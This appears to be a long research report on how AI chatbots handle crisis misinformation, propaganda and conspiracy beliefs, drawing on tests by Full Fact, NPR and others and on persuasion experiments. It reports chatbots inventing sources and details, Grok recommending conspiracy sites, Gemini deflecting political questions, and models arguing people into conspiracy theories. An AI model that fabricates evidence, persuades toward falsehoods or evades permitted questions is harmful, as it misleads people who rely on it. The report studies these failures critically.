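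ASL19 selected these examples, so they show that such errors happened but not how common they were. The errors matter because someone who saw the graves, was unsure and asked a chatbot could have come away convinced that a real atrocity was a hoax, when without asking they might have remained unsure.

The wording and even the language of a question could change the answer. One AI-generated video showed missiles falling in an even pattern, like rain, with no sound on impact. In English, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave it a date. In Arabic, it answered that the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the MediaWise digital literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows, partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as an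 investigator would.

Mahadevan recommends narrow questions, such as asking for any visible text or for what is too blurry to identify. He advises against "Is this real?" because it prompts guesses that go beyond what is visible. The advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone who has given up on sorting truth from fabrication. Most people type "Is this true?", and someone who can break a video down into questions about license plates and uniforms can already do most of the checking herself.

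### What changed once a fact-check existed

Full Fact ran the most useful independent test of chatbots in 2026, because it asked the same questions before and after the facts were available. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, some about the war and others about emergencies in Britain, such as the March arson attack on a Jewish charity's ambulances in Golders Green, London.

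| What the picture or video was | Errors before the fact-check | After the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of the Golders Green ambulances on fire | Grok: real | Grok corrected itself, citing the fact-check |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash: real | Grok still wrong |
| Market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
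| Fire near Glasgow Central Station | Grok and ChatGPT: Tel Aviv; Gemini 2.5 Pro: an old video | No later error listed |
| Fake image of an Iranian children's funeral | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro: real | No later error listed |

ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow fire shows how convincing a wrong answer can be. It named an Israeli outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. Readers have no obvious way to tell such invented details from real research.

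Of the 39 errors, 33 came before Full Fact published its article and six came after. Five of the six were earlier mistakes that a chatbot repeated, and in the sixth Grok corrected one error but introduced another. The drop suggests that a published fact-check helps a great deal, but other reports on the same events appeared in the days between the two rounds and may explain part of it. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so the error rate can't be calculated.

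OpenAI and Google disputed how realistic the test was. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google made a similar complaint and added that the Gemini models were out of date. It retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. X did not respond.

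The objections have some merit, particularly the one about links, because a model that can't open a post has to guess what it shows. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted the company about the errors. By then the fact-checks were presumably online, so the retest is poor evidence of how the same website would have answered on the first day.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on falsehoods that fact-checkers had already documented. That is consistent with Full Fact's results and with how Grok changed its answer about the airport video within a minute. In a crisis, an assistant's accuracy depends mostly on what fact-checking people have already done and whether the assistant can find it.

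AI assistants sometimes can't find fact-checks that people have already done. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked crawlers, the automated programs that AI companies use to read websites. Another 22.6% didn't know whether they did, so the true share could be anywhere from about one in seven to more than one in three. Fact-checkers may have good reasons to block crawlers, since they need visitors to justify their funding and assistants often use web pages that their users never visit. But if a site blocks the crawler behind a search service, the assistant may be unable to retrieve the fact-check and will have to use whatever else it finds.

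ASL19 wants fact-checkers to treat AI assistants as part of their audience. Fact-checkers could check their crawler settings and use ClaimReview, a standard format that lets software identify a claim and the fact-check addressing it. The same openness helps dishonest publishers, some of whom already plant content to steer chatbots' answers. These steps also wouldn't speed up fact-checking. If people stop writing Community Notes because Grok is quicker, Grok will lose some of the evidence that improved its answers.

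### Warnings, refusals and referrals

Most proposals for making assistants safer in a crisis are meant to make them less confident. The CETaS researchers want chatbots to show a pop-up during an incident, warning users that they cannot rely on the results. They also want AI companies to share threat intelligence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and want the British government to set thresholds for when an AI-driven falsehood calls for an official response. Full Fact (2026) finds that Britain still has no clear system for resolving uncertainty about information during a crisis.

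A pop-up is easy to build, but it shows the same warning on correct and incorrect answers, so it can't help people tell which are which. Unless it persuades people to wait or look elsewhere, it can only lower their confidence in everything the chatbot tells them. The Canadian video about AI disinformation had much the same effect.

Google goes further in its search engine. It withholds AI summaries for breaking news and instead shows a row of "Top Stories" from news outlets, as the Reuters Institute illustrates with searches about the Iran war. This leaves the first hours to journalists and shows original reporting to people who might otherwise have read only a summary. It won't do much for people who have stopped trusting those outlets. It also applies only to search, and anyone can still ask a chatbot the same question.

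The European Union's Digital Services Act includes a crisis mechanism that may require large platforms to adjust their recommendations and promote official information, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (2025). The article suggests building on this with a "crisis mode" for feeds, and showing people typical fakes in advance, such as exaggerated storm damage before hurricane season. Both measures could reach people who never ask a chatbot anything, as long as they still look at a feed.

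Whether an assistant should decline to judge depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a correct answer does someone one unit of good, a wrong one does *k* units of harm, and saying nothing does neither. An assistant that is right with probability *p* then does more good than harm on average when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. Before the Community Note appeared, at most 66% of Grok's replies about the airport video were right, so the break-even value of *k* was at most about 1.9 (0.66/0.34). *k* may be lower than that for someone arguing about the video online, but it is surely higher for a family deciding whether to drive to the airport.

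This calculation assumes that declining to answer does no harm, which is doubtful for a person who has withdrawn. If Satta is right that people stop checking when the effort outweighs the benefit, then someone who asks for the first time in months and is told "I cannot verify this" gets nothing for her effort and may conclude that she was right to stop. But a confident answer that turns out to be wrong could put her off for longer. The CNTI interviewees forgave their chatbots' mistakes, although they followed current events and could spot some of them.

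There is little direct evidence on how an honest "I don't know" affects people. The nearest may be Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment with the fake Obama video. The deceptive clips left more viewers unsure, but their effect on trust was too small to distinguish from zero. That is mildly reassuring, though those viewers had not asked a question and had little at stake, while people who turn to a chatbot during an attack may have a great deal at stake.

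A refusal is likely to do less damage if it makes clear that something is not known *yet*. On the first day in Minab, an assistant could have answered that a school had been hit, that Factnameh had traced certain clips to it, and that responsibility was in dispute. People would have learned what was known, what was still open, and whose work to follow. That answer would also have been more accurate than either "this is real" or "I can't tell".

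For years, users of LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, have been able to send a doubtful link to a chatbot that compares it with claims people have already checked. If nothing matches, the user can forward the message to human fact-checkers. Stockwell reports that the service handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta ran a similar "Tipline" on WhatsApp during the 2024 Indian elections, using detection software and human experts to judge whether videos and voice notes were AI-generated. The chatbot in such a system doesn't have to guess, because questions it can't answer can go to a person. But human checkers still need hours or days, and a frightened person may not wait.

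Declining to judge also has a drawback when the evidence is good enough to decide. In September 2026 an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Copilot misled nobody, but ChatGPT and Gemini were more useful. In NPR's test during the 2025 war, by contrast, Claude's refusal was arguably better than the two wrong attributions.

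A person who consulted all of these assistants could not easily tell when the cautious one was right. She is also unlikely to consult them all. If the first assistant declines to answer and the second answers immediately, she will probably accept the answer, but in the first hours of an attack the assistant that answers may be the one that found the fewest reasons for doubt.

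## How chatbots answered when tested on known falsehoods

Chatbots have an easier task once a falsehood is weeks old and somebody has traced its source. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about false stories that foreign governments and their allies had spread. The chatbots rejected the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than search engines. In other tests since October 2025, researchers have found fault with 14% to 90% of answers, so it matters what each team asked and what it counted as a failure.

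### Thirty questions about propaganda

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that had spread on behalf of Russia, China or Iran since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. The researchers wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true and asked why it had happened. NewsGuard typed all 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the internet.

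NPR then checked whether each of the 180 answers opened with a correct answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR rated an answer that did all three a debunk, one that did none a complete failure, and anything in between "muddled". It judged the gist of each answer and did not check every sentence, so a debunk could still contain smaller errors.

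One of the false stories blamed Ukraine for shelling a Ukrainian monastery, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Russia had shelled it in June, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The leading question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", and a chatbot that simply tried to be helpful would have offered a motive. All six instead said the premise was wrong, and Gemini attributed the claim to a Russian campaign to deflect blame. NPR would presumably have scored an answer as muddled if it had listed possible Ukrainian motives and only later mentioned that the attacker was in dispute.

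The average of three-quarters would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way if the 180 answers were unrelated. But they covered only 15 stories, and a story that misled one chatbot may well have misled others, so the true margin is wider.

### Chatbots against search engines

NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and compared how often each tool failed to challenge the false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with nine misleading links and one good fact-check passed. Nor did NPR count a chatbot's answer as this kind of failure if it repeated the falsehood but added a doubt near the end. Both rules suit a patient reader, but someone who has given up on sorting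 truth from fabrication may open only the first link or read only the first paragraph.

The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so their advantage seems to come more from evaluating sources than from finding cleaner ones. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunk and summarized it for him in English, which few people would have managed with a list of links.

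AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links, though they still rejected the false stories more often than not. Google's AI Overview debunked most of them, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

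This is a problem for anyone hoping that AI will reach people who have given up. People who deliberately open a chatbot get the tool that did best, but 77% of Americans see AI summaries, which did worst, without asking for them. People who have stopped checking are more likely to see the summaries than to open a chatbot.

### Tests with worse results

For its report *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), the think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika on a single day before Scotland's May election. It asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies, and 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors. Some gave the wrong election date or told voters to bring ID they did not need. The services also invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism allegation.

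In *A Scottish Post*, Robinson gives error rates for four of the services: 56.4% for Replika, 46.2% for ChatGPT, 21.8% for Gemini and 9.0% for Grok. If the overall average counts each service equally, about 37% of Google AI Overviews' answers must have had errors. Replika is an odd choice for election questions, but leaving it out only lowers the average to about 29%.

People were asking such questions in real life. In Demos's polling, 20% of UK adults said they had used a chatbot or AI search for information about the May elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.

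The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the largest test of news answers in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). In an earlier round, in December 2024, BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The drop may not mean much, because the second round covered many more countries and languages.

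In the United States, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered questions about voting rules and deadlines. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% were wrong in a way that could mislead a voter. One answer gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

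| Test | Published | Subject | Answers that failed on the widest measure | Answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | October 2025 | News | 45% | 20% |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | US elections | 90% | 36% |
| Demos | May 2026 | Scottish constituencies | n/a | 34% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | August 2026 | Foreign propaganda | about 25% did not clearly reject the falsehood | n/a |
| Innovating for the Public Good | November 2026 | US voting rules | n/a | 14% |

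### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in scoring. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many topics to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error, so the 90% figure does not mean that chatbots are nearly always wrong about elections. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reported that the 45% in the EBU and BBC study falls to 20% when only major factual errors count. Figures that count only factual errors still range widely, from 14% to 36%.

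The subject matters at least as much. NPR asked about stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, whereas little reliable material may exist about a minor candidate in one Scottish constituency. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher who studied questions to Grok, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which language models received summaries of fact-checks by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance across the possible verdicts, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. This suggests that NPR's 75% is near the favorable end of what people can expect, since its false stories already had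 fact-checks.

Pictures are harder for chatbots than text. In Full Fact's (2026) analysis, all five mistakes that chatbots repeated after a fact-check was online were about what a picture or video showed. For example, four models said an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, was real, and two older Gemini models still said so after the fact-check. The only other later error came from Grok. It first claimed that Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass", and when Full Fact asked again, it wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

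The wording of a question can also change the result. A leading question is a harder test than "did this happen?" because the chatbot has to contradict the person asking. NPR's average combines both kinds. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, kept them apart in a larger test. It put 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones about disputed claims to six models for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Someone who has begun to doubt a story is more likely to ask a neutral question, while someone who already believes it would ask a leading one, so a single average fits neither of them well.

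Live web search has ended chatbots' refusals and increased both their correct and their false answers. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false news claims in August 2024, they declined to answer 31% of the time and, according to The Decoder, repeated falsehoods 18% of the time. A year later, with search built in, they never declined but repeated falsehoods 35% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*. The share of answers that debunked the claims must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%. So for every 100 questions, users got 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. If declining to answer does no harm, that was an improvement only if a false answer does less than about 0.8 times (14/17) as much harm as a correct one does good.

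The version of the model matters too, though less than companies suggest. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was newer at the time, made two of the five repeated mistakes. ISD tested the default consumer versions, which most people see. Those are probably the right ones here, because someone who has lost interest in the news is unlikely to pay for a better model or change the settings.

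Results also go out of date quickly. Google's AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links for many election questions around 2 February 2026, midway through a study described in States United's *AI and Elections*. After NPR shared failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for those searches. That fixes the searches NPR tested, but it doesn't show how Bing would handle a new false story.

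The ranking of chatbots also changes from test to test, which gives a friend little basis for recommending one as reliable. Grok made the fewest errors in Scotland but three of the six later errors in Full Fact's list. ChatGPT was among the worst in Scotland, but on American voting questions it was wrong or outdated one time in ten, compared with one time in three for Claude. A chatbot's country of origin can matter even more. Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing*.

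### What the person would have done instead

The EBU and BBC study measures chatbots against what a good journalist would write. That standard makes sense for broadcasters, because an assistant that misquotes them damages their reputation. But the public, including people who have given up on finding out what is true, has no flawless fact-checker that replies within a minute. Even the professionals who rated posts on X agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time.

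A search engine is a fairer comparison for people who still search. Wack made this point to NPR, noting that search tools were never neutral either. Caulfield thought that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic", and chatbots do well by this standard. But the comparison assumes that the person would otherwise have typed in a query and looked through the results, and a withdrawn person has stopped making that effort.

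Someone who has given up on sorting truth from fabrication would usually check nothing if she didn't ask a chatbot, which is a weak alternative. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), only 3% of British adults felt very confident that they could tell genuine political information from fake. But low confidence doesn't mean that people believe everything. Suppose the chatbot endorses the falsehood in all of the 25% of cases where it fails to debunk it, and she accepts whatever it tells her. Asking would cut her false beliefs by more than a third if she would otherwise have believed 40% of such stories, but multiply them by five if she doubted almost everything and would have believed only 5%.

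A chatbot might also persuade the doubter to accept some true reports, but NPR's test can't show how often. All the test stories were false, so a chatbot that called everything false would have scored 100%.

### Errors that look like correct answers

The missing true stories matter because they determine how far a user should trust a "yes". Suppose a chatbot wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and endorses 25% of false ones. The table shows how it would answer a person who asks about 200 claims if half are true, as among the posts people doubted on X, and if a fifth are true.

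| Claims asked about | Confirmed | Wrongly confirmed | Rejected | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true, 100 false | 120 | 25 (21%) | 80 | 5 (6%) |
| 40 true, 160 false | 78 | 40 (51%) | 122 | 2 (2%) |

The chatbot is equally good in both rows, but when fabrications are plentiful, about half of its confirmations are wrong, while its rejections are almost always right. The real figures would be less alarming because some of NPR's failures were muddled answers that included a warning. Even so, if the chatbot sounds equally sure when it confirms a claim and when it rejects one, users have no reason to trust its confirmations less.

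A warning may also be hard to find. When the researchers asked about a false story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it had found no official confirmation. Wack doubted that such a caveat does much good after several paragraphs repeating disinformation.

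The usual signs of a careful answer don't help much either. Forum AI found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, as The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports. Levy argues that people judge testimony by cues, and here the cues are misleading. Readers could catch some mistakes by opening the links. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, though most of these claims were unsupported rather than invented. But the CNTI interviewees, who followed current events, seldom opened the links.

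Those interviewees more often asked a second chatbot. That catches fewer mistakes when both chatbots tend to make the same ones. If two chatbots each fail on 25% of false stories, independently of each other, they will disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), which alerts the user, and both will fail on about 6%. If they fail on the same 25%, they will never disagree, and the user will get the same wrong answer twice for each of those stories. Wack's findings suggest that errors overlap to some extent, since they cluster where good sources are missing.

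Some errors do vary from day to day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a project in which fact-checkers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, and many answers were accurate. But some answers presented outdated information as current or gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, so a person who asks only once can't tell whether she got one of the correct answers.

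Caulfield has a simple way to improve an answer, which he calls taking a "second whack" at the question. After the first reply, he asks the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and give a summary. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better and that this is almost always worth doing. That is an expert's experience and not a result of the test, but the request doesn't hint at which answer the user wants. It also takes only one sentence, so someone with little patience could manage it, though they would have to know the trick and remember to use it on answers that already look finished. The companies could make this unnecessary by having the assistant recheck its sources before it replies.

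## Conspiracy believers who talked with a chatbot

NPR and NewsGuard scored chatbots' answers, but a correct answer helps only if it changes the reader's mind. The best evidence that this happens comes from experiments with people who believe conspiracy theories.

These believers distrust official accounts, so they resemble people who have given up on sorting truth from fabrication more than SZ's subscribers do. But they have usually reached a firm conclusion and can list their reasons for it, while people who have given up no longer reach conclusions. The experiments therefore test whether an AI can persuade people who reject the usual authorities, and are weaker evidence about people who no longer care which authority is right.

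### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a three-round conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo either argued against the theory by answering the participant's own evidence or, as a control, discussed an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again.

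Belief fell by about 20% among people who discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot, and the drop was still there two months later. It held for many different theories and for people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants' belief in popular conspiracy theories they had not discussed also fell, by about 2.5 points out of 100, and their intentions to act on such beliefs shifted. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

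In June 2026 Science published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules described in the article did not match those in the published code, and that a merging error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The corrected files, released in September, cover 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 first reported and still show a drop in belief of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). These replications are reassuring, especially since Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on most of the published follow-ups.

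Most people still believe the theory after a 20% drop in belief. In a 2026 replication with a newer model, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Among participants who started above the midpoint, 23% finished below it, meaning they came to think the theory was probably false, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most of the other believers who talked with the chatbot were less sure of the theory but still believed it.

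### Facts or manner

The effect could arise because people defer to a machine they think is neutral, warm to a patient listener, give in to long answers, or are persuaded by the evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans in two experiments, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| What participants got | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
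|---|---|
| *First experiment (GPT-4)* | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment (GPT-5.2)* | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
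| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the AI still said the theory was false but relied much more on stories, metaphors and the harm such beliefs do to others, and the effect was about a third of its usual size. The first experiment could have missed smaller differences from the other variations, because it could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points.

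Trust in AI helped but wasn't essential. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 points larger, and belief still fell by almost 11 points more among people with fairly low trust than in the control group. Conspiracy believers in these samples also trusted AI about as much as non-believers did. These results are more encouraging than the German survey's, in which people who distrusted the media used AI for politics less. The results may differ because the experiments gave participants an AI to talk to, while the Germans had to choose to use one.

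The same arguments seem to work when people think a human is making them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was an "expert". This made no detectable difference. Of those told they had an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The researchers conclude that a human with the same facts could do as well, though few people could have them ready for whatever theory a stranger names. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed with health conspiracies despite people seeing them as AI.

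People's opinion of a particular chatbot matters more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A chatbot's conversational manner can also do harm when its facts are wrong. Penn State researchers found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

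### Why a verdict can do less than an argument

Most people who check something with an AI want a verdict, and the evidence that verdicts help is weaker. DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans political headlines, some with ChatGPT's assessment. ChatGPT recognized about 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did.

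ChatGPT's errors were part of the problem. When it called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it was unsure about a false headline, they believed it more, perhaps because they took "unsure" to mean "possibly true". Some participants could choose whether to see the assessments. Those who chose to were more likely to believe false headlines, but no more likely to believe true ones. They may have differed from the others to begin with, but the result is still concerning because people normally use these tools by choice.

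The two lines of research differ in more than verdicts. Many popular conspiracy theories are decades old and have plenty of rebuttals for a model to draw on, while headlines are often new. DeVerna and colleagues used an early ChatGPT, before web search became standard. They also tested both true and false items, so they could measure how well people told the two apart. The conspiracy experiments mainly measured belief in one false theory, so part of the drop could reflect greater doubt about everything.

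Two other experiments compare the approaches more directly. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. AI conversations tailored to each person's claim lowered their confidence in it more than simply telling them it was wrong. Another team gave some believers a list of 15 checked facts about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, with citations from outlets including Fox News and CNN. The list lowered belief only about one point more than a chat about cats and dogs did, while a conversation lowered it by seven. So even good evidence may do little if it doesn't address a person's own reasons.

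Bayes' rule suggests why telling people that a theory is false does little to persuade those who distrust the source. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that the government staged an attack, which is odds of 4 to 1. An AI tells her that the theory is false. She thinks any mainstream source would say this with 95% probability if the theory were false, and with 90% probability if it were true, because the source would be covering it up. Her odds become 4 × 0.90/0.95, or about 3.8 to 1, so she is still 79% sure.

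An argument can get around this if she can assess it herself. Suppose her reason is that jet fuel burns too cool to melt steel. The AI can point out that steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall, because it loses about half its strength at around 600°C. She can look that up without trusting the government. If she thinks what she has learned is twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, her odds halve to 2 to 1, and she is 67% sure. That drop is close to the average change in the 2026 experiments.

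This explanation also suggests a limit. The method works by addressing a person's reasons, and someone who has withdrawn may not have any. If her position is "who knows?", the AI has nothing specific to answer and would have to build a case from scratch for someone who hasn't asked for one.

### Events still unfolding

A model can draw on decades of published work to answer a theory about the Kennedy assassination, but a theory three days old has had almost no scrutiny. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on this problem, which included the fact-list comparison, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views of the Trump shooting 3 to 11 days after it, and 1,042 people with such views of Charlie Kirk's assassination 6 to 8 days after it.

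Conversations of about seven minutes lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, compared with the cats-and-dogs chat. That is about half the effect on the mostly older theories in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot Trump, so the model relied less on facts and more on stressing how much was still unknown, asking questions and recommending credible sources. It told one participant, in effect, that missing information isn't evidence of a cover-up. More was known about Kirk's killer, so the model argued much as it did about old theories.

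So explaining why something is uncertain can reduce a false belief, although ChatGPT's "unsure" label increased belief in false headlines. But people who believed less in a plot did not always believe more in the official account. After the Trump shooting, trust in the official explanation did not rise measurably, perhaps because there hardly was one. After Kirk's death, it rose by 5 points compared with the unrelated chat, but not measurably more than among people who read the list. Some of the people who talked about the Trump shooting may have ended up believing nobody, and someone inclined to withdraw could easily stop trying to find out what happened.

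However, the follow-up to the Trump experiment measured something close to a sense that finding out the truth is hopeless. Two months later police caught a second gunman, and the team asked earlier participants about that event. People who had discussed the first shooting with the AI had about half the comparison group's odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. If half of the comparison group said this, about a third of those who had talked with the AI would have said it.

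This is among the most encouraging results for reversing withdrawal, but it comes from 270 believers who came back and an experiment that was not preregistered. The preregistered Kirk follow-up found no effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the gap shrank to 2.3 points and could have been due to chance.

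Even a week after an event, models can get basic facts wrong. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly insisted that he had not been murdered. Neither experiment covers the first hours of a crisis, which is when Grok gave contradictory answers about the airport in Tel Aviv.

### The same method can promote a theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about it. Because these people had not made up their minds, they are probably closer than committed believers to people who have given up on sorting truth from fabrication. Across several advanced models, the truth had no consistent advantage. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated it more informative when it argued for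 the conspiracy.

Scott Alexander described the same problem with Velikovsky, whose arguments and critics each convinced him in turn, and an AI that argues well doesn't solve it. But the results depend on who instructs the model and how. Telling it to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused to promote them almost every time. A later correction also reversed the damage.

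*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested how ordinary chatbots, which aren't instructed to change believers' minds, respond to questions about conspiracy theories. In November 2024 the researchers posed as "casually curious" users and asked six chatbots, including Grok in two modes, about nine theories. Five were old, such as the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and four concerned recent events, such as the supposed rigging of the 2024 US election. Some questions were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

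Most chatbots described the theory and then countered it with facts, Perplexity most consistently. Gemini avoided 36 of the questions, usually political ones, by giving a stock reply and suggesting a Google search. Grok often presented the theory and the evidence against it as equally credible, especially in "Fun Mode", a jokey setting that is no longer on the menu. When asked whether Trump had rigged the election, Fun Mode joked about smoke and burnt toast and concluded that "the truth, much like dark matter, remains elusive". When asked about 9/11, Grok wrote that it had debunked the inside-job theory and then recommended websites that promote it.

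A believer could take a non-committal answer as support. Such an answer may be worse for someone who suspects that the truth can't be known, because it matches her view. Nearly all the chatbots were non-committal on the Kennedy assassination, perhaps because real questions about it remain open. The form of the question made little difference, as the chatbots countered the theory they were asked about in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones.

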